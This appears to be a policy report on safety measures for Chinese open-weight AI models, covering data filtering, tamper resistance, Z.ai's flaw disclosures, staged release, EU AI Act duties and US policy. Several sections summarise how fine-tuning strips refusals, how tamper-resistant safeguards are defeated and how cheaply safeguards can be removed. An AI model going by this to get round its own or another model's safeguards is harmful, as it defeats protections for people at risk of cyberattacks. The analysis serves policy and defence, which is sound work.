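A developer that has published a model's weights can't correct every copy or watch how people use them. A safety measure therefore lasts only if it limits the model's abilities before the weights are published, or if it works outside the model, for example by repairing the software that hackers attack. Chinese developers tried both approaches in the second half of 2026. Tencent and Moonshot left hacking material out of their models' training, and Z.ai warned software projects about flaws its AI had found.

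Trained refusals do not last, because fine-tuning can remove them and leave the underlying skill intact. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data, hardware and expertise.

### What Tencent and Moonshot removed

When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work. The Straits Times reports in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company left out material on developing exploits, penetration testing and reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to see how it works). ITHome reports that it kept material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which are small programs that show a flaw is real.

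Defensive and offensive skills are hard to separate here. A proof of concept may only crash the target, and an attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the machine, which is the step Tencent tried not to teach. But a working crash gives the attacker a useful start. The exclusions also limit the help available to defenders, who use reverse engineering to study malicious software and penetration tests to check their own networks.

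Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company also concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent owns both laboratories that audited the model's hacking ability, Xuanwu and Keen.

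On 20 November Tencent published the weights with a system card, which describes the company's safety tests, their results and the known risks. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) reports that the release also included the pretrained base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions and decline some of them. A base model has few refusals to remove, so most of the protection in that version probably comes from the choice of training data.

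When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, shortly after the Chinese government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, it said that hacking material had got into two parts of the training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* identifies them as the mid-training texts, which a model reads between its general training and final refinement, and the reinforcement-learning environments, where it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming exercises.

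If scores on Moonshot's internal hacking test are shares of tasks completed, the removals doubled the failure rate from 9.5% for the comparison version to 19% for K3.1 Pro, which still completed 81% of the tasks. An attacker can also retry failed tasks. If failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, but the model probably fails some tasks every time.

The small effect is unsurprising. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later training. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training texts. It also received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and general programming practice improves hacking ability. So the removals only limited how much better the new model became at hacking.

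#### Who has checked the results

Outsiders could not test K3.1 Pro's weights until Moonshot published them in early November. Anyone with enough hardware can now measure how well the model hacks. But Moonshot has not published the comparison version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders still can't measure how much difference the removals made. Neither Sunil and Baptista nor ITHome gives a comparable pair of scores for Hy4.

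AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, but no similar government test of K3.1 Pro or Hy4 is known. Struppek and colleagues independently tested how willing K3.1 Pro was to help, but did not measure how capable it was.

Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. That seems fair, given the published results. The most informative test would be to fine-tune the filtered models on hacking material and see how quickly the ability returned, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before release. Neither company has announced the result of such a test.

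### How long filtering holds

The best evidence on that question comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts relevant to biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then had a small AI model judge the flagged ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

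The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Safeguards that earlier researchers had added after a model's main training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

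This result is encouraging for open-weight models because it held when the attacker had the weights and could change them. But the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt. An attacker can therefore supply some of the missing knowledge through scientific papers or a connected search tool, without fine-tuning the model.

The result may also not carry over to Hy4 and K3.1 Pro. Hy4 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may work out more from ordinary textbooks and scattered remarks. Dangerous biology also depends heavily on specialised facts, which tend to appear in documents that a filter can recognise, whereas hacking depends more on programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. A program such as ARTEX supplies the hacking tools, so the model doesn't need to know how to build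 them.

Filtering training data can only help models that haven't been trained yet, and attackers can still choose a model from a company that doesn't filter.

Filtering suits legitimate users better than many other restrictions. A vaccine researcher who needs a filtered model to discuss a pathogen can give it the relevant papers, as long as the model is good at reading them. An attacker can do the same, but must first find the relevant papers and recognise which ones are wrong.

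### Training a model to resist changes

When a model already contains dangerous knowledge, some researchers try to train it so that later fine-tuning fails to bring back the behaviour they have suppressed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known version, TAR, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

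Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then examined TAR and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the fine-tuning could defeat defences that had looked strong in the original tests, and concluded that such tests can easily make a safeguard seem more durable than it is. After release, attackers can spend years trying new attacks beyond those the developer chose to test beforehand.

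Özcan and colleagues mention two related ideas. Machine unlearning is meant to erase selected knowledge from a finished model, but it is unclear whether it works on large models or whether an attacker can reactivate the knowledge. Deep-Lock would encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify the model. Anyone with the key could share it, however, and the developer would decide which changes to allow. With Deep-Lock, for example, DeepSeek could have stopped Perplexity from removing R1's political censorship.

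Critics say that these methods either weaken a model's useful abilities or are too easy to bypass. Özcan and colleagues accept that all of them have problems but think it is far too early to dismiss them. That is a reasonable argument for funding more research, but it does not help a company deciding now whether to publish a dangerous model, because no method has yet withstood the range of attacks that would follow a popular release.

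Safeguards against modification would also have to withstand fine-tuning by users who mean no harm. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A manufacturer that adapts a model to its production line might weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests without noticing.

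### Z.ai's warnings before GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried to make the targets harder to attack. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety work. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, while My Big Plunge says customers could already use the model through Z.ai's programming products and API. Either way, Z.ai could still cut off access.

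Z.ai had reason to be careful because, it said, GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than expected during the later stages of training. The company reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score and well ahead of Kimi K3's.

Z.ai worked with security teams in China to look for flaws in open-source software, which companies worldwide build into their products. Experts checked the findings and removed duplicates, leaving 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. The flaws were in operating systems, browser engines, web applications and other widely used programs.

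Z.ai set up a public ledger to track the flaws. At launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, about 2%, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. This is normal, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but it meant that outsiders could not check most of Z.ai's count at the time.

#### What two weeks buys

A delay helps only if people use it to repair the flaws. The volunteers or employees who maintain a program have to read the warning, confirm the flaw, write a fix and publish it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, so two weeks is very short, particularly for a small project that receives several reports at once.

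When Z.ai published the weights later in August, anyone who downloaded them could use GLM-5.3 to search the same 269 projects for the same flaws. Keeping the list secret then protected the projects less, because an attacker might no longer need it. Some of the flaws were probably still unrepaired, unless a great many projects had moved unusually fast.

The maintainers Z.ai had contacted and organisations that install updates quickly, such as large cloud companies, benefited most. A hospital with old equipment may not install the repair for years. The review did not cover companies' private software, although Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot argues open weights in general let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

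Anthropic gave defenders a head start with its closed Mythos Preview model. Organisations with access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They count GLM-5.3 among the models that have since reached a similar ability, so the head start lasted less than five months. Anthropic could keep its own model restricted indefinitely, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing a comparable one.

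Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. CAISI, which sells no products, published its own assessment on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable at hacking. Both assessments were published after the weights, so neither could affect the release.

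Unlike a change to a model, a software repair can't be undone by fine-tuning, and the flaw stays fixed whichever model an attacker uses. But programmers keep writing software with new flaws, and a stronger model will find flaws that GLM-5.3 missed, so the developer would have to repeat the review before each major release.

Özcan and colleagues suggest a comparable measure for biology, in which companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Someone who learned something dangerous from an uncensored model would still have to obtain the material, and the supplier does not need to know which model gave the advice. Screening works only if suppliers do it consistently, because a determined customer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

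### Releasing a model in stages

Many Chinese developers already offer a model as a service before they publish its weights, which gives them some time to notice misuse. Tencent waited 16 days after launching Hy4 to publish its weights but only two days for the smaller Hy4 flash, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

Two days is hardly enough to learn much about misuse. Even 16 days may reveal mostly ordinary faults, because a criminal who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them. Outsiders also had little chance to influence the decision on Hy4, because Tencent published the system card on the same day as the weights, as it had promised, and by then the release was irreversible. If the company had published the card on 4 November, independent researchers would have had two weeks to object.

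In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter system with several steps, in which the most dangerous models might never reach the general public.

1. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology agree on thresholds of risk and on how to test for them.
2. The developer tests each model before release. It publishes a model openly if there is credible evidence that its risks are under control, which the authors expect to be true of most models.
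3. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer lets only approved researchers download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access to sensitive records in this way.
4. Other researchers can use a sandbox, an environment where they can question and test the model without getting its weights.
5. Some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and most of the world would then have no access to them.

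The main advantage of this plan is that fewer decisions are irreversible. A developer can start with a sandbox, see what researchers find, and publish the weights later, but it can't publish the weights first and then confine the model to a sandbox.

Restricting downloads to approved people stops working once anyone leaks the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. UK Biobank can require its users to keep its medical data secure, but leaked weights are useful to far more people than leaked medical records. A sandbox is safer against leaks because the weights stay on the operator's machines.

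#### What it would cost

Researchers would lose some of the access that has made open models valuable for safety work. Rager and colleagues, for example, could compress Perplexity's model and test the result because its weights were public. A sandbox could allow such tests by letting researchers run their own modified models in it, but the operator would have to build and supervise the tools for this.

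Approval would be easier for a professor at a well-known university, who can prove who they are and why they need a model, than for an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Independent researchers find many of the faults in open models. Özcan and colleagues themselves argue that open weights let start-ups, teachers and governments use tools that would otherwise be unavailable to them.

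A small firm that wants to build a product would not qualify as a scientific user under the third step. It would have to use an older open model or pay for a closed one, while a large company could negotiate its own access. This matters especially to customers who chose a Chinese open model because they could not or would not send their data to a Chinese API.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that verified access and sandboxes need continuing money, staff and infrastructure, which the developer would have to provide. For a start-up such as Moonshot, a sandbox would use some of the scarce chips that open release lets it save, and would bring less of the fame that attracts employees and customers. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead help people adopt existing open models, which is cheaper but wouldn't draw attention to a company's new model.

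Restricting a model would be easier to justify if other developers followed the same rules. If Moonshot restricts a model and DeepSeek publishes one with the same abilities a month later, researchers and small firms lose a month of access to Moonshot's model and defenders gain a month to prepare. That may still be worthwhile for a model that can break into hospital computer systems, but it isn't for one that is only slightly more capable than those already available.

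The table compares the measures. The entries for filtering separate hacking from biology because the evidence is so different.

| Measure | What it stops | How long it lasts | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving hacking material out of training | Some exploits; K3.1 Pro still scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test | Until someone teaches the model the missing skills; nobody has published how long that takes | Anyone can test the released model; only the developer can check the training data |
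| Leaving dangerous biology out of training | Answers from the model's own knowledge, but not its use of documents a person supplies | Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in experiments with small models | Anyone can test the released model; only the developer can check the training data |
| Training a model to resist modification | Some fine-tuning attacks | Until an attacker finds settings that work | Anyone with the weights, but a successful test does not rule out other attacks |
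| Warning software projects before release | Attacks through the flaws they repair | As long as users keep the repaired version installed | The projects at once, and everyone else after disclosure |
| Screening DNA orders | Purchases of sequences that suppliers recognise as dangerous | As long as suppliers keep screening | Suppliers, and regulators who inspect them |
| Offering a hosted service first | Misuse that the developer notices | Until it publishes the weights | Mostly the developer |
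| Limiting downloads to approved researchers | Downloads by everyone else | Until a copy leaks or a rival publishes an equally capable model | The developer and the researchers it approves |
| Offering a sandbox | Private copies and unsupervised changes | As long as the weights stay secure and no rival publishes an equal | The operator, and researchers within the limits it sets |

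## Who is responsible when a Western company hosts a Chinese model?

If an American cloud company runs Kimi K3 for a German insurer's customer service chatbot, European law holds Moonshot responsible for the model and the insurer responsible for the chatbot. It places few obligations on the cloud company. American law has no rule that controls published weights. In practice, each company can say that another should have tested the model.

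### The chain from developer to user

When a customer types a question, the insurer's software adds its own instructions and sends both to the cloud company, which runs K3 on its own chips and returns an answer. Moonshot takes no part in this, and learns nothing about the exchange unless a contract entitles it to usage data. The cloud company downloaded the model files from Hugging Face, which has no further role.

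| Party | Example | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot | Its training data and its own tests | What the model learns, and whether to publish it |
| Model-sharing site | Hugging Face | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Whether a page stays up |
| Modifier | Perplexity | Its own changes and tests | The new version, until it publishes that too |
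| Inference host | Together AI, MWS Cloud | Requests, answers and payments, as far as its privacy terms allow | Filters, account checks and the version it runs |
| Application maker | Airbnb | Its users, and what its product does with the answers | Instructions, connected tools and human checks |
| User | A guest asking for a refund | The answers | Their own requests |

Moonshot knows most about how K3 was made and can see least of how people use it. The host is in the opposite position.

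By August 2026, more than ten companies were selling access to K3, and Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of their revenue from it. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected", according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb's statement does not name the providers or mention any filters or tests they apply.

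The delivery company DoorDash says it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal tampering), accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). These sensible measures protect DoorDash from the model, but they would not protect a hospital if someone rented the same model to break into its network.

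Companies that supply a model usually use the accompanying documents to pass responsibility to whoever uses it next. Under the MIT and Apache licences, the developer accepts no liability. DeepSeek advises hosts to install a filter, but does not require it. NVIDIA lists an older model from the Japanese company Rakuten in its catalogue, with a notice that the model is not NVIDIA's own. On the page for its newest model, Rakuten tells whoever deploys it to make sure "appropriate safeguards are in place". A host can then pass the duty to its customer by contract. The hospital has no contract with any of these companies, so it would have to rely on the general law of negligence or product liability.

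### Kimi K3 under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as a provider. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

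Moonshot is K3's provider. Under the guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository is the provider, and a first upload for download in the EU puts the model on the market. This applies even though the download is free and Moonshot is in Beijing. Hugging Face does not become the provider by storing the files. The cloud company probably isn't the provider either, because under the Act that depends on who first made the model available in the EU, and Moonshot had already done so.

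The insurer has separate duties as the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product that contains the model. For example, it must design the chatbot to tell customers they are dealing with a machine.

If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider instead of the developer. Tencent's 2025 licences, which did not apply in the EU, may have shifted responsibility for some models in this way. K3's licence and the Apache licence Tencent chose for Hy4 contain no such exclusion.

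#### What open-source models escape

The EU AI Act requires providers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

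K3 may not qualify for this relief. The Act requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, but K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement first. Hy4's licence does not raise this problem.

The relief ends if a model presents a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider must then assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This makes sense, because publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it but doesn't make it less useful to an attacker. The Act's preamble also notes that developers may find it harder to comply after an open release.

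The law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. By this estimate, a model with 104 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The table shows the same calculation for four models.

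| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 18 trillion |
| Hy4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Up to 16 billion | 104 trillion |

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. If the newer models used similar amounts, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max are probably over the threshold. K3 probably is too, since it seems to share its base with K3.1 Pro. Hy4 could be on either side. V4.1-Flash is probably well below, although reinforcement learning and other later training also count toward the total.

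The threshold therefore probably misses the Chinese model that attackers have used most. A small, efficient model takes less computing to train and is also cheaper to run thousands of times in attacks on other people's networks. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but the Commission would have to show this itself.

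Moonshot could also dispute the classification. The Act targets capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", much the same test as in the Seoul commitments, and Moonshot could cite the British and American tests in which K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models at developing exploits. Moonshot would have to prove its case, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument. It could not avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the guidelines say that a capable model with safeguards still poses a systemic risk.

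#### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who fine-tunes K3 does not normally take over Moonshot's duties. The guidelines' indicative test for when they do is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. If that figure is unavailable and the model presents a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which for a model of K3's size is about 5 trillion tokens of further training.

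This rule spares small companies that adapt a model to their own work, but it works badly for safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model. That would be far less than a third of the cost of training it. So a person could remove every refusal from K3 and publish the result, and by the computing test Moonshot would still be the only provider. The test is only indicative, so the Commission might treat this case differently, but the guidelines give modifiers little reason to expect that.

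### Reaching a developer in Beijing

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative is a contact for regulators' questions and document requests. It can't change the model, and appointing one doesn't give the Commission any assets to seize if Moonshot refuses to pay a fine.

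The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The maximum is the higher of the two, so even a start-up with little revenue could be fined €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part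 in informal talks. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, and it is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer received one.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies further down the supply chain. If the insurer in the example can't get documentation from Moonshot, it can complain through that channel.

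Timing is the bigger difficulty with open weights. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold. They can learn this before training ends, so the Commission should hear about a large model before its release. But Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the service, and the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An order issued after publication can stop Moonshot from offering the model in Europe, but it can't retrieve copies already downloaded.

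The large cloud companies give the Commission some indirect influence over Moonshot. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code for model providers. Their signatures cover models for which they are the provider, so signing does not commit them to testing K3. But a company with a large European business would probably stop selling a model that the Commission had restricted, and Moonshot would lose its share of that revenue. A small host outside Europe would have much less reason to stop.

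### Rakuten AI 3.0

These rules depend on people knowing which model they are using. On 17 March 2026 Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, released Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by Geniac, the Japanese government's AI programme. On the model's page, Rakuten (2026) names itself as the developer and gives the size as 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. It says it drew on "the best from the open-source community", but the page never mentions DeepSeek.

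Developers who opened the configuration file for Rakuten's model, which tells other software how to load it, found that it listed DeepSeek V3 as the model type. According to KOCPC, a technology blog, the number of layers and other dimensions also matched V3 exactly. This is strong evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design. It does not quite prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, because a company could train new weights on the same published design. But that would have cost far more than adapting V3, and it would be odd for a company starting from scratch to copy every dimension exactly.

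Rakuten's page for an earlier and much smaller model, RakutenAI-7B, says plainly that the model is based on Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral AI. A customer comparing that page with the newer model's page could reasonably conclude that only the 7B model had a foreign base.

KOCPC also reports that critics accused Rakuten of removing DeepSeek's MIT licence notice and only later adding a separate notice file. KOCPC is a blog and therefore weak evidence for the details, but the copyright notice matters because it is how later users learn where a model came from. If Rakuten started from the original V3 weights of December 2024, it should also have passed on the older DeepSeek licence's list of banned uses, which Rakuten's Apache licence does not contain.

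The AI Act would not necessarily make Rakuten the provider. By the approximation used above, DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, so Rakuten would have had to train V3 on nearly 5 trillion more tokens to pass the one-third test. If V3's figure were unavailable, the threshold would be much lower, at about 150 billion tokens, because V3 is not presumed to present a systemic risk. Rakuten has not said on the model's page how much training it did, so a European customer can't tell from the page whether to ask Rakuten or DeepSeek for the documents the Act requires.

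The omission also affects safety testing. A bank that knew Rakuten AI 3.0 came from V3 could look up DeepSeek's published safety results for V3 and test for built-in censorship. Without that knowledge, it might do neither and might miss a warning about V3.

Rakuten AI 3.0 was easy to identify because it is a large public model whose maker left the configuration unchanged. Few people use it, judging by the 81 downloads its page showed for one month. A company that offers a modified model only through an API doesn't publish a configuration file. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, but Cursor's users can't confirm this by inspecting the model's files.

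### What American law covers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect, and nothing had replaced it by August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. Even if it had taken effect, the framework would hardly have affected K3, because it governed exports from the United States and K3 comes from China.

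Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies may supply to it. American hosts have still been able to offer its GLM models because they can download the files without supplying Z.ai with anything.

Since July 2026, officials and lawmakers have put forward several ways to go further.

- July: The debate in Washington turns to banning open models by country of origin or requiring labels that state it, according to Cheung and Wang. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says the government could sanction Chinese companies that copied American models through distillation.
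- Early September: Congress advances the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and objects to the bill, but its account of the two aims agrees with The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
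- 20 November: Two House committees publish 12 recommendations after a seven-month investigation. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials", as Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports.
- November: The administration considers making companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources could not say whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

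None of these is known to have become a binding rule. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found no blanket ban by mid-October and no new blacklisting over distillation. In November, Reuters reported that officials had still stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. An older, narrower Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and the committees want to extend it to other Chinese developers. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

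American companies have conflicting commercial interests in whether open models are restricted. In July the head of Nvidia published a letter warning against "premature restrictions on open models", signed by about two dozen companies and groups including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft was soon negotiating with Moonshot over K3, so both would lose business under a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain some business, because Chinese models compete with theirs on price.

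A label or ban based on origin needs a rule for modified models. If Rakuten AI 3.0, a modified Chinese model, counts as Japanese, a Chinese developer can avoid the ban by having a foreign partner fine-tune its model and rename it. If every model derived from a Chinese one counts as Chinese, the rule covers thousands of models, including some that contain substantial work by other developers, such as Multiverse's cut-down version of R1.

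A bill of materials, a list of a product's components, would suit modified models better because it could name both DeepSeek and Rakuten. It would work well for companies that want to comply, but someone hiding a model's origin could leave it off the list, and an inspector might then have to compare the models' weights. Even an accurate list would only show a buyer where the model came from. Uren makes a similar complaint about the House report, which warns that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models. He calls this "a bit handwavy" because any AI system may have hidden faults and companies should prepare for them wherever it was made.

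### Does hosting abroad make a model safer?

Defenders of hosting argue that a Western host adds supervision that a downloaded copy lacks. A host can check who its customers are, filter their requests, keep records and close accounts. It can also replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. This supervision matters most for the largest models, which few people can afford to run themselves. A host in Virginia or Frankfurt also has to obey local courts, while Moonshot may not have to.

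Hosts can do all of this, but there is less evidence that they do. In the hacking operations that Check Point studied, only an Anthropic model's safeguards interrupted the work. The Chinese models may have run on their developers' services, on other hosts or on private machines, so the finding doesn't show that Western hosts in particular failed to supervise them. But if strict supervision were normal wherever people buy access to Chinese models, Check Point should have seen more interruptions.

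Competition also discourages hosts from supervising their customers. A filter costs money to run and sometimes blocks honest customers, who can quickly move to another host with the same model. Anthropic can be stricter because its customers can't get Claude from a host it hasn't approved. A criminal who wants to use an open model only needs to find the least careful host.

The opposing argument is that hosting makes everyone feel safe because each party assumes another has done the testing. The records support much of this. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. A host therefore often has little to review before it adds a model. An application maker may assume that a model on a well-known cloud service has been examined for safety, when the cloud company has checked only that it runs.

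Some users check the models themselves. DoorDash assumes that the model may be unsafe, and the House committees obtained internal evaluation records during their investigation. But an application maker naturally tests for problems that might hurt its own business, such as a wrong refund or leaked customer data. A delivery company doesn't need to know whether Kimi can write a browser exploit, because its customers will never be able to ask the model for one.

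The developer, a government body or the host has to run that kind of test. The developer is best placed because it can still decide not to publish, and the AI Act rightly gives it that duty for the most capable models. If the developer publishes no results, a large cloud company is the next best choice because it has the hardware and security staff to test a model before adding it, and it could share the results with smaller hosts. Neither the AI Act nor any American rule on published weights clearly requires a cloud company to test K3 before selling access, but Moonshot and its hosts could settle who does the testing in their separate agreements.

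## How has the Chinese government treated open models?

The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since 2017, and Xi Jinping endorsed it in a speech in July 2026. The government's main rules for generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in China, so they hardly affect a developer that only uploads weights. Officials have warned that open models help criminals. Specialists disagree about whether the government has decided how to balance openness against security.

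### Official support since 2017

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) lists "Open-Source and Open" as one of its four basic principles. It calls for companies, universities and research institutes to share their work, and for civilian and military researchers to share results. Webster points out that the phrase had a broader meaning then, because the drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Luong cites Baidu's Apollo, a shared platform for self-driving cars, as an example of what Chinese companies built in those years.

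In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan that aims to spread AI through almost the whole economy by 2035. One item is devoted to open source. Under the plan, universities should consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and counting such contributions as staff achievements. The plan also calls for Chinese projects with international influence and describes AI as an "international public good".

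The current five-year plan, *China 15th Five Year Plan* (National People's Congress, 2026), which the legislature approved in March 2026, says less about open source. One sentence calls for building an open-source system and improving how it operates. A separate box on international cooperation calls for a technology system and developer community open to the world.

The government does not tell any company in these passages to publish the weights of its best model. The AI Plus plan comes closest by calling for openness in "models, tools, and datasets", but a company could do that by publishing a small model or a dataset.

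Other parts of the state have added practical help. Shanghai's government plans to support more than 200 high-quality open-source projects by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025). Chen and He (2026), citing industry ministry figures, report that a national open-source AI community has more than 11 million users and hosts more than 70,000 models. It gives Chinese developers an alternative to Hugging Face.

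Luong connects this support with the growth in open models. According to Epoch AI, the total number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The much faster Chinese growth is weak evidence for the effect of policy, because Beijing had backed open source for five years before the surge, and the surge began after ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush to build language models. The government claimed a higher total of 1,509 open releases by July 2025, probably because it counted modified versions that Epoch leaves out.

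### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

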